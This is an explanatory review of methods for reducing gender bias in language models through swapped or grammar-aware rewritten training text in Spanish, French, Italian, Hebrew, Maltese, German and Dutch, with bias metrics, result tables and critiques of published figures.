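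The repair step might not fix this. In "el ingeniera alemán", "ingeniera" looks most out of place because its neighbours are both masculine. A program that replaced the least likely word could easily put "ingeniero" back, which would make the phrase grammatical but undo the swap. Tokpo and Calders worked only on English, where this problem hardly arises.

### Rephrasing with a large language model

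Context-CDA, the method of Parihar and colleagues, swaps gendered words in the ordinary way, then prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase the whole sentence with more context.

A filter then removes the sentences that the smaller model finds most ambiguous. For each sentence, the program samples several rephrasings and groups those that have the same meaning, which it tests by checking whether each one implies the other. It adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates the semantic entropy:

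SE = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_C) / C,

where C is the number of groups and p₁ to p_C are their probabilities. If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. With four equally likely meanings it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The program discards the 30% of sentences with the highest values and trains the smaller model on the rest.

The first two rows of the table show how often, in percent, a model scores a stereotyped sentence higher than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The third row shows how often it scores a meaningful continuation higher than a meaningless one.

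| Measure | BERT: untreated | BERT: swapped | BERT: rephrased | GPT-2: untreated | GPT-2: swapped | GPT-2: rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, stereotyped | 60.0 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped | 58.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| StereoSet, meaningful | 79.9 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 75.3 |

Rephrasing recovers most of the lost fluency, but it reduces bias only slightly more than plain swapping does. On one test of GPT-2 it reduces bias less, although Parihar and colleagues write that their method does best on every measure of bias. The differences in bias are about one point, and the table in their paper has no margins of error.

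Rephrasing also makes the copy differ from the original in more than gender. When the larger model adds context, it can add stereotypes too, for instance by giving the female engineer a family and the male one a promotion. The filter could also remove the wrong sentences, since a small model may find a female carpenter harder to interpret because its training text rarely mentioned one. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard valuable complex examples.

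### Prompting a model to do the whole rewrite

The simplest way to use a large language model is to give it a sentence and ask for the same sentence with the gender reversed. This requires no training pairs or word list. Tokpo and Calders tried this on a few English examples and found that ChatGPT generally did it well, though it left some names unchanged, especially those of public figures. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 changed the name of the beauty contest "Miss Earth" to "Mister Hero". These are single examples, so we can't calculate an error rate from them.

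For languages other than English, a related task gives some idea of what can go wrong. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models edit sentences in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The models didn't have to reverse gender. They had to change a text's topic (from politics to science, for example), or whether one sentence follows from another, while editing as little as possible. Four kinds of error came up repeatedly:

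- **Copying.** The model returned the sentence unchanged, in 6.7% of cases for topics and 2.1% for the other task.
- **Negation.** It added a word like "not" where the task called for a deeper change.
- **Inconsistency.** The new words contradicted the rest of the sentence.
- **Wrong language.** It answered in another language, usually English, most often when the target was a language such as Arabic or Swahili.

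Copying is also the typical failure of the trained Spanish rewriter. An inconsistent rewrite could make a person a woman in one clause and a man in the next. Larger and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes than these three, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. A program can also catch copies and answers in the wrong language. When Wang and colleagues removed both from their training data, the classifiers they trained on it became more accurate overall.

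They also compared direct editing with editing in English and translating the result. The translated versions were on average 15% less similar to the original sentences and 38% less fluent. This supports working directly in the target language for gender reversal, where most words should stay the same.

### Removing gender

A program can also rewrite a sentence so that it no longer shows anyone's gender. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) presents a system for French that replaces masculine plurals with collective nouns, so "les lecteurs assidus" (the avid readers) becomes "le lectorat assidu" (the avid readership). "Lectorat" is always masculine, whoever the readers are. Verbs and adjectives have to change from plural to singular, and sometimes change gender, so this rewriting also requires grammar-aware software.

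The researchers compiled a dictionary of 315 collective nouns and wrote rules for the grammar. They trained two models, T5 and M2M100, on sentences that the rules had produced, and also prompted Claude 3 Opus, a large language model from 2024. They then compared the output with 500 sentences that they had rewritten by hand. Word error rate is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to reach the hand-written version, as a share of its length:

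| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.5% |
| Rules | 3.9% |
| T5, trained on the rules' output | 5.5% |
| M2M100, trained on the rules' output | 5.4% |
| Claude, basic instruction | 12.3% |
| Claude, told which collective noun to use | 4.5% |
| Claude, asked to correct the rules' output | 10.1% |

With only a basic instruction, Claude's sentences were about as far from the hand-written ones as the originals were. This is partly because the measure penalises any wording that differs from the hand-written version, including good alternatives. But Claude also used nouns that don't fit, such as "négoce" (trade) for "marchands" (merchants). When the prompt specified the noun, Claude did nearly as well as the rules.

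Asking Claude to correct the rules' output made it worse. In one case, it changed "la rébellion cachée" (the hidden rebellion) back to "les rebelles cachés" (the hidden rebels), restoring the masculine plural the rules had removed. A language model used to polish rewritten text can reverse the rewriting, so it's worth checking its output for this.

Neutral text gives a model different evidence from reversed text. Suppose a French corpus has 90 mentions of "les policiers" (police officers, masculine) and 10 of "les policières" (feminine), and that 60 of the masculine ones mean officers in general. The table shows what each treatment would do:

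| Treatment | les policiers | les policières | la police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Add reversed copies | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Replace general mentions | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Add neutral copies of general mentions | 90 | 10 | 60 |

Reversal makes the two phrases equally common. Replacing the general mentions cuts the ratio from 9:1 to 3:1, but only by making the masculine phrase rarer, without adding any mentions of female officers. If the neutral sentences are added alongside the originals, the ratio doesn't change. A feminine adjective next to "la police" doesn't help either, because it agrees with the noun and carries no information about the officers.

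Unlike reversal, neutral rewriting keeps the meaning of general statements, since "la police" can still refer to a mixed group. It also avoids dividing everyone into men and women. But it works only where a suitable collective noun exists, and there is none for a single engineer. Doyen and Todirascu also cite studies of human readers in which neutral wording did less to counter male associations than other inclusive forms. They didn't train a language model on their neutral text to see whether its stereotypes weakened.

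## Swapping and rewriting compared in four languages

In 2019, Zmigrod and colleagues compared naive swapping with grammar-aware rewriting by training language models on the resulting text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Rewriting weakened gender stereotypes in all four languages, while swapping did so in only some. Rewriting also damaged the models' grammar less than swapping did, except in Hebrew.

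### Three versions of each corpus

For each language, the researchers took one million sentences from a May 2018 version of Wikipedia. They trained one model on the original sentences, one on a corpus with swapped copies and one on a corpus with rewritten copies. They made copies only of sentences containing a noun from their lists, about 200,000 each in Spanish and Hebrew, 100,000 in Italian and 70,000 in French. Most of the training text was therefore the same for all three models.

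The model was a recurrent network that *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (Mielke and Eisner, 2018) had used as a baseline for a more complex model. It takes pieces of words as input. To make the pieces, a program starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair, in this case 50,000 times. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in parts, so "exoskeleton" becomes "ex", "os", "kel" and "eton". If "ingeniera" were split into "ingenier" and "a", the model could apply some of what it had learned about male engineers to female ones.

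The baseline was a sensible choice for its time, since it did at least as well as the elaborate model in all seven languages of a Wikipedia test, including Spanish and French. Mielke and Eisner note that splitting words suits languages that build forms by adding endings, unlike Hebrew or Arabic, where the inside of a word often changes too. But Hebrew usually marks the feminine with an ending, so it's unclear whether this difference mattered here.

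### The stereotype log ratio

Zmigrod and colleagues chose to test language models because the standard bias tests for word embeddings don't carry over to languages with rich morphology. Their measure compares how probable the model finds a masculine phrase and its feminine counterpart at the start of a sentence:

stereotype log ratio = ln [ P("El ingeniero bueno …") / P("La ingeniera buena …") ]

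The two phrases mean "the good engineer", male and female. The dots stand for every possible way of continuing the sentence. Nobody has to list the continuations, because their probabilities add up to 1 once the opening is fixed. What remains is a product of ordinary next-word probabilities:

P("El ingeniero bueno …") = P(El) × P(ingeniero | El) × P(bueno | El ingeniero)

A ratio of 0 means that the model assigns the two openings equal probability. The masculine phrase is more probable when the ratio is positive, and the feminine phrase when it is negative. Because the paper writes only "log", without a base, the conversions below assume natural logarithms. A ratio of 1 then means that the masculine phrase is about 2.7 times as probable as the feminine one, and a ratio of 3 means that it is about 20 times as probable.

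The researchers combined every noun on their lists with four adjectives. They expected "good" and "bad" to apply equally to men and women, and "smart" and "beautiful" to reveal stereotypes. The paper lists these translations (Hebrew in Latin letters here), with the masculine form first:

| Adjective | Spanish | French | Italian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | bueno, buena | bon, bonne | buono, buona | tov, tova |
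| bad | malo, mala | mauvais, mauvaise | cattivo, cattiva | ra, ra'a |
| smart | inteligente (both) | intelligent, intelligente | intelligente, intelligenti | chakham, chakhama |
| beautiful | hermoso, hermosa | bel, belle | bello, bella | yafe, yafa |

The ratio reflects how common each article is as well as stereotypes about jobs, because the article's probability is part of the score. If 12% of Spanish sentences began with "El" and 8% with "La", that alone would add ln(12/8) ≈ 0.41 to the ratio for every noun. Lu and colleagues measured the probability of an occupation after "he" or "she", so the frequency of each pronoun didn't affect their score.

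Masculine generics also raise the score. "El ingeniero" can mean engineers in general, so a model that had learned ordinary Spanish usage would score above zero even without a stereotype about engineers. This makes zero a questionable target, but it matters less for comparing the three models, which are all tested on the same phrases.

### The grammaticality log ratio

The second measure compares a correct phrase with the same phrase after only the noun has changed gender:

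grammaticality log ratio = ln [ P("El ingeniero bueno …") / P("El ingeniera bueno …") ]

The researchers did the same calculation for "La ingeniera buena" against "La ingeniero buena" and averaged the two results. A higher average means a stronger preference for correct agreement.

Averaging the two comparisons is necessary because either could mislead on its own. A model trained on few examples of "ingeniera" would give "El ingeniera bueno" a low probability because the noun is rare, and this would look like a preference for correct grammar. In the other comparison, the noun's rarity lowers the probability of the correct phrase, so the two effects cancel.

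So each noun needs sixteen phrases, four for each adjective. The Spanish test has 259 noun pairs and 4,144 phrases, and the Hebrew test has 1,520 phrases.

The wrong phrases are exactly what a noun-only list produces from the correct ones. For example, naive swapping turns "El ingeniero bueno" into "El ingeniera bueno". The measure is therefore very good at detecting whether a model has learned this specific error, but a poor guide to the model's grammar in general. It can't show whether the model also became more tolerant of "la mesa rojo" (the red table, with a masculine adjective).

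### Results in the four languages

On average, rewriting cut the stereotype log ratio by a factor of 2.5. The factor was lowest in Italian, at 1.2, and highest in Spanish, at 5.0. This factor applies to the logarithm, so the change in probabilities depends on the starting point. For instance, if the log ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.0, the masculine phrase goes from about 12 times as probable as the feminine one to 2.7 times.

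Spanish raises that average considerably. If 2.5 is the plain mean of the four factors, French and Hebrew must average about 1.9, and the mean without Spanish is only about 1.7. A team working on another language should probably expect a factor closer to 1.7.

The paper doesn't explain the weak result in Italian. Poor word forms are an unlikely cause, since the model that produces them was more accurate in Italian than in any other language. Two other causes seem more plausible:

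- **Unchanged articles.** When Naik and colleagues trained an Italian version of the agreement model, it rarely marked articles for a change of gender. If the 2019 version had the same weakness, much of its Italian output would have resembled naive swapping.
- **A faulty test phrase.** The list of translations gives "intelligenti" as the feminine of "smart", but this is a plural, and the singular is "intelligente" for both genders. If the test used the plural, the feminine phrase was wrong in a quarter of the comparisons, which would make women look less probable both before and after the rewriting. Suppose this added 1 to the average each time. A fall from 2.0 to 0.5, a factor of 4, would then appear as a fall from 3.0 to 1.5, a factor of 2.

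Naive swapping also reduced stereotyping in some of the languages, but the paper's text doesn't name them or give averages for swapping. These results appear only in a bar chart.

For Spanish, Zmigrod and colleagues also looked separately at words stereotyped towards men and towards women, defined as words with at least three quarters of their occurrences in one gender. A model that copied the counts exactly would give a word at that threshold a log ratio of about 1.1 (ln 3) towards that gender. They report a clear reduction for such words. This check is important because nouns that lean equally towards men and towards women can cancel out in an overall average, and the paper doesn't specify whether its main averages ignore the sign.

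Rewriting did better than swapping on grammaticality in Spanish, French and Italian, but not in Hebrew. In the first three, it sometimes also did better than the original corpus. The paper's abstract reports reduced stereotyping "without any sacrifice to grammaticality", but this is true at most as an average over the languages.

The researchers attribute the Hebrew result to their rewriting being less accurate in that language. Naive swapping probably also does less harm in Hebrew, where the article is the same for both genders.

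The Hebrew test is also weaker than it looks, because *yafe* and *yafa* (beautiful) are spelled the same in ordinary Hebrew, and the article doesn't change with gender either. If the test followed the published list, the "wrong" phrases with this adjective were identical to the correct ones, so their grammaticality ratio was zero for every noun and model. This would shrink the differences between the three Hebrew models by a quarter but leave their order the same.

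The paper's chart of grammaticality makes the differences look larger than they are. Its axis labels start at 1, whereas the axis in the slides by Zmigrod and colleagues starts at 0. If the axis starts at 1, a score of 2.0 looks twice as high as a score of 1.5, though it is only a third higher.

### The engineer example

The paper gives exact numbers for one Spanish noun. These are the log probabilities of the four phrases with "good":

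| Training text | El ingeniero bueno | El ingeniera bueno (wrong) | La ingeniera buena | La ingeniero buena (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −27.63 | −32.22 | −31.34 | −33.22 |
| Swapped | −27.80 | −27.06 | −31.65 | −32.80 |
| Rewritten | −28.50 | −33.49 | −30.46 | −33.56 |

All the probabilities are tiny because very few sentences start with any particular three words. A log probability of −27.63, for example, is about one in a trillion. The comparison depends only on the differences between log probabilities. With the original corpus, the stereotype log ratio is −27.63 − (−31.34) = 3.71, so the good male engineer is about 41 times as probable as the good female one. He is 47 times as probable after swapping and 7 times after rewriting.

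"Good" turns out to be an unusual case. The next table gives the stereotype log ratio for each adjective. The paper doesn't print the averages in the last two rows, which come from its list of log probabilities and cover this one noun only:

| Adjective | Original | Swapped | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3.71 | 3.85 | 1.96 |
| bad | 0.58 | −1.27 | −0.27 |
| smart | 2.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| beautiful | 2.47 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
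| Mean | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Mean, ignoring minus signs | 2.43 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

In absolute values, swapping cut the ratio by about a third and rewriting cut it by more than half. By the simple mean, swapping did almost as well as rewriting, but only because a strong preference for men with "good" and a preference for women with "bad" partly cancel. Swapping did slightly better than rewriting with "smart" and "beautiful". The main text of the paper shows only the phrases with "good", the adjective on which swapping looks worst.

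The results for grammar are much more one-sided. These are averages over the four adjectives:

| Comparison | Original | Swapped | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "El ingeniero" over "El ingeniera" | 3.94 | −0.66 | 4.53 |
| "La ingeniera" over "La ingeniero" | 2.04 | 1.06 | 2.96 |
| Grammaticality log ratio | 2.99 | 0.20 | 3.74 |

The model trained on the swapped corpus rated "El ingeniera" 1.6 to 2.1 times as probable as "El ingeniero" with all four adjectives. It gave the incorrect phrases beginning with "El ingeniera" 56 to 174 times the probability that the model trained on the original corpus gave them. It had learned the error and lost almost all of its tendency toward correct agreement with this noun.

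Rewriting raised the grammaticality ratio above that of the original corpus, even though the rewriter misses about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish. A likely reason is that female engineers are rare in Wikipedia, so the rewritten copies gave the model many more examples of "ingeniera" with the right article. The test phrases also suit the rewriter, because the article and adjective are both linked directly to the noun. Its typical mistakes, such as "La ingeniera parece cansado", don't occur in the test.

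### Where the remaining stereotype comes from

The four phrases for each adjective make it possible to split the stereotype ratio into two parts. One is the model's preference for the masculine article and adjective when the noun stays the same. The other is its preference for the masculine noun when the article and adjective stay the same. Each part is the average of two comparisons, and together they add up to the stereotype log ratio:

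| Preference for the masculine | Original | Swapped | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and adjective | 1.48 | 1.86 | 0.10 |
| Noun | 0.95 | −0.86 | 0.78 |
| Stereotype log ratio | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The totals for this noun, 1.00 and 0.88, are similar but have quite different causes. Naive swapping left the articles and adjectives masculine, as expected from copies like "El ingeniera bueno", and pushed the noun past zero toward the feminine. Its fairly low score results from these two opposite imbalances. Rewriting almost removed the imbalance in the articles and adjectives but did little about the noun.

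Wrong endings near the noun seem to matter for bias, but less than simple counting suggests. Naive swapping adds no new examples of "la ingeniera", yet the correct feminine phrase became 4 to 17 times more probable in three of the four cases. The model must have applied some of what it learned about "ingeniera" after "el" to the same word after "la".

Swapping's overshoot on the noun is harder to explain, because simple counting would make the two nouns about equally likely after "el". The paper gives one number per phrase and no margin of error, so the overshoot and the noun imbalance that remained after rewriting could each be an accident of a single training run.

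### Two problems in the published numbers

Zmigrod and colleagues print a stereotype ratio of 6.2 for the swapped phrases with "good", but their own rows give −27.8 − (−31.6) = 3.8. The recalculated ratio is close to the original 3.7, so swapping changed the stereotype very little, whereas 6.2 would mean that swapping made it much worse. The other two ratios in that row are correct. The 6.2 appears in the first version of the paper, and the second version is worth checking before quoting the figure.

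The phrases with "bad" are a more serious problem. The translation list has "malo" for a man, but the test phrases use "mal", as in "El ingeniero mal". Spanish shortens "malo" to "mal" before a masculine noun ("un mal ingeniero") but not after one. After a noun, "mal" normally means "badly", so the phrase could continue as "El ingeniero mal pagado" (the badly paid engineer). The feminine phrase, "La ingeniera mala", is an ordinary way to describe a bad engineer, so the ratio compares phrases that aren't equivalent.

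Without "bad", the mean stereotype ratio is 3.04 for the original corpus, 1.76 after swapping and 1.27 after rewriting. All the remaining ratios are positive, so they don't offset each other in the mean, and rewriting's advantage over swapping is clearer than in the mean over four adjectives. The mean grammaticality ratios hardly change, at 3.01, 0.19 and 3.74 respectively. If the whole Spanish test used "mal", the problem also affects a quarter of the comparisons behind the published factor of 5.0.

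French has a similar difficulty, because no single masculine form of "beautiful" fits every noun on the list. The list gives "bel", which is correct only before a noun that starts with a vowel sound, as in "bel ingénieur". A doctor would be a "beau médecin".

### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence about grammar is stronger than the evidence about stereotypes. In the engineer example, the loss of agreement after swapping is large, appears with all four adjectives, and has an obvious cause. The advantage of rewriting on stereotypes is smaller and depends on the adjective and the averaging method. One noun is not enough evidence for a conclusion about Spanish, let alone the other languages, but the published averages for swapping appear only as bars in a chart.

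The experiment also didn't test anything between a noun list and the full rewriter. The paper doesn't describe its swapping in detail, but the scores for "El ingeniera" suggest that it left articles unchanged. A somewhat better program could also change any article right before a swapped noun. The researchers didn't train a language model on the output of their simple agreement rules, so we can't tell how accurate a rewriter has to be. Perhaps correcting the articles alone would bring most of the benefit.

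Every noun in the test was also on the list that the program used to alter the corpus. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained on balanced text about engineers and nurses becomes fairer about a job that isn't on the list. This matters because no list is complete.

The researchers also don't report perplexity, so the effect on fluency beyond these three-word phrases is unknown. They didn't test the models on a practical task such as translation or text classification. They used only four adjectives, none of which concerns, for example, family life or competence at a particular job.

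The models' published settings imply roughly 40 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas current models have billions. A larger model trained on more text might preserve Spanish agreement better, because its training data would contain far more correct examples, or it might learn the exception for swapped nouns more precisely. The 2019 results don't show which would happen.

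There is some evidence that swapping still reduces bias in newer models, but it comes from English. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions and continued training from an intermediate stage. At both model sizes, this narrowed the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The one-billion-parameter model started with the larger gap and improved more. English pronouns raise none of the agreement problems at issue here, so this result supports counterfactual data augmentation in general but is not evidence for either method in Spanish.

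No one seems to have published a replication of the three-way comparison. Naik and colleagues reused the rewriter, but only for translation systems. The closest later experiment, on Maltese in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, trained models on text swapped with a word list but had no grammar-aware version for comparison.

Much of the software needed to repeat the experiment is public, including the rycolab code for the rewriter and Mielke and Eisner's code for the language model, released as *spell once*. But the instructions for the rewriter don't cover the test of the language models, so someone would have to generate the phrases again from the noun lists. They could also correct "mal" and "intelligenti", train each model several times and publish the numbers for all four languages.

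## Later tests of swapped and rewritten text

Since 2019, researchers have trained models on swapped text in Maltese, French, German and Dutch, and on rewritten text in Spanish, French, Italian and Ukrainian. Bias scores fell in many of these tests. None of the studies compares the two methods, and most don't check whether the models still handle gender agreement correctly.

### A swapped word list in Maltese

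Galea and Borg carried out the Maltese experiments in *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025). They tested BERTu, which was trained only on Maltese, and mBERTu, a multilingual model with further training on Maltese. They used 411,000 training sentences that neither model had seen and a list of 193 word pairs. The program altered 17.4% of the sentences and, judging by the audit described earlier, about a quarter of these contained grammatical errors. They also kept the original sentences, so faulty ones made up only about 4% of the training text.

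One of their two measures of bias was CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs (1,508 in the English original) in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. An invented example is "She is too emotional to lead" and "He is too emotional to lead". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotyped sentence.

A score of 50 is neutral because a model with no overall bias would rate the stereotyped sentence as more likely in half the pairs. A score below 50 means the model more often rates the stereotyped sentence as less likely, so a lower score isn't always better. A model can also score 50 and still be biased on individual pairs, since strong biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

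The model's preference depends only on the words that the two sentences share. As Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, explain, the test hides these words one at a time and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives them:

sentence score = Σ ln P(shared word | all the other words in the sentence)

In the example, the model predicts "is", "too", "emotional", "to" and "lead", but not "she" or "he", so the result doesn't depend directly on which pronoun is more common.

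The second measure, SEAT (Sentence Encoder Association Test), compares the lists of numbers with which a model represents sentences. It extends an older test for single words, for which Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, give this formula:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over male words a − average of cos(w, b) over female words b

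The cosine similarity, cos, is higher when two representations are more alike. A positive result means that w is closer to the male words. SEAT puts the words into simple sentences, calculates the average association for each of two topics, such as maths and the arts, and divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation. A score of zero means that the two averages are the same. Bartl and colleagues note that even the creators of SEAT had doubts about its validity.

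The table shows both scores before and after training. In the dropout runs, the models trained on the same text without swapping, while the program switched off random parts of the network:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs: before | Swapped | Dropout | SEAT: before | Swapped | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu (Maltese) | 55.40 | 49.19 | 53.92 | 0.530 | 0.460 | 0.737 |
| mBERTu (Maltese) | 51.20 | 48.83 | 50.16 | 0.540 | 0.462 | 0.345 |
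| BERT (English) | 60.50 | 55.60 | 57.15 | 0.620 | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| mBERT (English) | 52.53 | 50.72 | 46.88 | 1.030 | 0.563 | 0.314 |

BERTu improved most clearly. Its CrowS-Pairs score went from 5.4 points above neutral to 0.8 below, while dropout lowered it by only 1.5 points. So most of the change probably comes from swapping, although dropout is only a partial control because it also changes how the model trains.

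For mBERTu, the score went from 1.2 points above the neutral value of 50 to 1.2 points below it, so it got no closer. Galea and Borg judged swapping the best of four methods, ahead of dropout, GuiDebias and Auto-Debias. The last two fine-tune a model specifically to reduce bias. On these two measures, swapping did do best for BERTu, but dropout did better on both for mBERTu. They also write that both scores fell for the English models, although their table shows BERT's SEAT score rising from 0.620 to 0.752.

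The Maltese version of CrowS-Pairs covers nine kinds of bias, and the paper gives no separate score for gender. Some of the change may therefore come from sentences about subjects such as race or age, though there is no obvious reason why swapping gendered words would affect them.

The study didn't measure fluency or test the models on practical tasks. It also didn't test gender agreement after debiasing, though the researchers already had suitable sentences. Before debiasing, they had BERTu complete "Hi taħdem bħala" (she works as), and two of its five most likely completions were "infermier" and "tabib", the masculine words for nurse and doctor. BERTu evidently made agreement errors before it was trained on any swapped text, and the paper doesn't report any completions from after the training.

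### Multilingual BERT in four languages

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, trained the multilingual model mBERT further on swapped Wikipedia text in English, French, German or Dutch. They then tested each version in all four languages.

They made their word lists by translating English ones and asking native speakers for more pairs. This was naive swapping, so agreement errors remained in French and German. The German list also pairs "er" (he) with "sie", which can mean "they" as well as "she", so swapping would turn "sie wohnen in Berlin" (they live in Berlin) into the ungrammatical "er wohnen in Berlin".

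Dutch is easier because its articles and adjectives are the same for men and women, as in "de goede leraar" and "de goede lerares" (the good teacher).

These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for gender alone. The last column shows training on unswapped text with dropout, in the same language as the test:

| Tested in | Before | Swapped English | Swapped French | Swapped German | Swapped Dutch | Dropout |
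|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 45.6 | 51.1 |
| French | 50.8 | 59.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| German | 60.9 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
| Dutch | 56.3 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 53.2 |

When the training and test languages were the same, swapping lowered the German score from 60.9 to 54.5 and the Dutch score from 56.3 to 53.0. The English score went from slightly below neutral to slightly above it, and the French score rose from 50.8 to 52.2, a little further from neutral.

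Swapped English and Dutch text lowered the German score slightly more than swapped German text did, even though neither contains any German nouns for women. The German result therefore may not show that swapping works despite agreement errors. In Dutch, unswapped text with dropout did almost as well as swapped text, so the swapping may have contributed very little.

The test was also small. Reusens and colleagues drew three samples of 40 sentence pairs, apparently for each kind of bias. With 120 pairs, the 95% margin of error for a single score is about nine points either way. Testing the same pairs before and after debiasing makes the comparison more precise, but most of the differences in the table could still be due to chance.

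Across all the languages and three kinds of bias (gender, race and religion), swapping left mBERT's average distance from 50 almost unchanged. SentenceDebias, a method that removes a bias-related component from the model's sentence representations, reduced it by 13%. The researchers did not measure agreement or fluency.

### A German bias score that measured grammar

A bias measure that works in English can fail completely in a language with gender agreement. Bartl and colleagues discovered this in 2020 with an association score, which measures how much a job title changes the probability of a word for a person. For "He is a kindergarten teacher", the calculation has three steps:

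1. Hide "he" and record the probability that BERT gives it.
2. Hide the job title as well and record the probability of "he" again.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the natural logarithm.

association = ln [ P(he | job visible) / P(he | job hidden) ]

A positive score means that the job makes "he" more probable, and a negative score means that it makes "he" less probable.

They chose 60 jobs using US employment statistics: 20 that women mostly do, 20 that men mostly do, and 20 with about equal numbers of each. They combined these with 18 words or phrases for people, such as "he" and "my mother", in five sentence patterns. The German sentences used the correct form of each job title, such as "Feuerwehrfrau" for a female firefighter.

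| Jobs | English: women | English: men | German: women | German: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores follow the statistics. Words for women score 0.50 for jobs that women mostly do and −0.83 for jobs that men mostly do. In German, words for women score about 2.1 and words for men about 1.4, whatever the job.

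The difference comes from how German job titles mark gender. In English, "engineer" could follow "he" or "she", so the model has to rely on what it has learned about engineers. In German, "Ingenieurin" already shows that the person is a woman.

Suppose the model gives "sie" (she) a probability of 0.1 and "er" (he) a probability of 0.2 when the job is hidden. "Ingenieurin" raises "sie" to 0.8, and "Ingenieur" raises "er" to 0.8. The scores are then ln 8 ≈ 2.1 and ln 4 ≈ 1.4, close to the real averages. The words for a female and a male nurse would give the same two scores, because only the grammar matters. In this example, the score for women is higher only because "sie" starts from a lower probability. Bartl and colleagues point to the feminine ending, which marks gender more clearly than the basic masculine form.

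Bartl and colleagues describe training only the English model on swapped text, and their paper gives no German scores after debiasing. Their bias measurement failed in German, so the result isn't evidence about how well swapping works there. *From Measurement to Mitigation* later incorrectly described the result as a failure of debiasing, saying that the method worked in English but was less successful in German.

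In English, the training narrowed the gap between the scores for men and women from 0.99 to 0.08 for jobs that men mostly do, and from 1.18 to 0.50 for jobs that women mostly do. But the paper doesn't report results from training on the same text without swapping. That text already mentioned men and women about equally, so some of the improvement may come from the text itself.

One remedy is to hide every word that could reveal the answer. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) uses sentences such as "____ trabaja como ____ en una empresa de tecnología" (____ works as ____ at a technology company). The model chooses between "Él" with "ingeniero" and "Ella" with "ingeniera". Both versions are grammatical, so the model can't use agreement to choose between them.

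Sun's score measures how unevenly a model's ten answers split between genders, from 0 for an even split to 1 for ten identical choices, so a model that always chose against the stereotype would also score 1. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.246, because ten coin tosses usually don't split evenly. The average gender scores for six models from 2023 and 2024 were 0.247 in English, 0.250 in French, 0.285 in German and 0.310 in Spanish. The English and French averages are almost exactly what random choice would give, though individual models differed a lot.

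SEAT may have a similar problem with grammar. Xiao and Li explain that language models' representations of Spanish and French words mix grammatical gender with social associations. In Spanish, "ciencia" (science) is feminine and "arte" (art) is usually masculine. Grammar could therefore move "ciencia" closer to words for women even in a model that associates science with men. Xiao and Li try to separate grammatical gender from social associations by estimating the effect of grammar from about 6,000 nouns for things in each language, then removing it from the representations.

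### Rewritten text in machine translation

Naik and colleagues tested rewritten text on translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian. They took sentence pairs from the training data of existing translation systems, swapped the English pronouns and rewrote the translations with the parser-based method. They then trained the systems further on both the original and the new pairs.

They also tried translating the swapped English automatically, much as in the Indian-language study, but this gave worse results. They suggest that the translation system added the same bias they were trying to remove.

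WinoMT, the test for gender bias, consists of English sentences with two people and a pronoun, such as "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car." Accuracy is the percentage of translations that give the right gender to the person the pronoun refers to, here the driver. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, again serves as a proxy for general quality.

The table compares rewritten text with an existing set of 388 sentence pairs written by hand, such as "The logistician finished her work." The BLEU figures are averages over the test sets for each language:

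| Measure | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the rewritten set, including originals | 413 | 1,019 | 1,041 |
| Gender accuracy: before | 55.8% | 53.5% | 41.2% |
| Gender accuracy: rewritten text | 77.2% | 70.6% | 57.3% |
| Gender accuracy: hand-written text | 76.8% | 78.2% | 56.8% |
| BLEU: before | 36.4 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| BLEU: rewritten text | 36.3 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| BLEU: hand-written text | 35.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 |

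Rewritten text raised gender accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points with almost no loss of translation quality. The hand-written sentences did about as well in Spanish and Italian and better in French, but they lowered BLEU more, probably because they are so similar to each other. Combining both sets with a random sample of ordinary training data gave the highest accuracy in Spanish (78.8%) and Italian (60.2%). In French, the combination reached 75.1%.

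Accuracy sometimes improved with little reduction in stereotyping. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 92.3% when the person's gender fit the stereotype for the job and from 52.0% to 75.4% when it didn't, so the gap fell only from 17.9 to 16.9 points. The gap narrowed more in French (from 30.8 to 22.0 points) and Italian (from 16.9 to 8.2).

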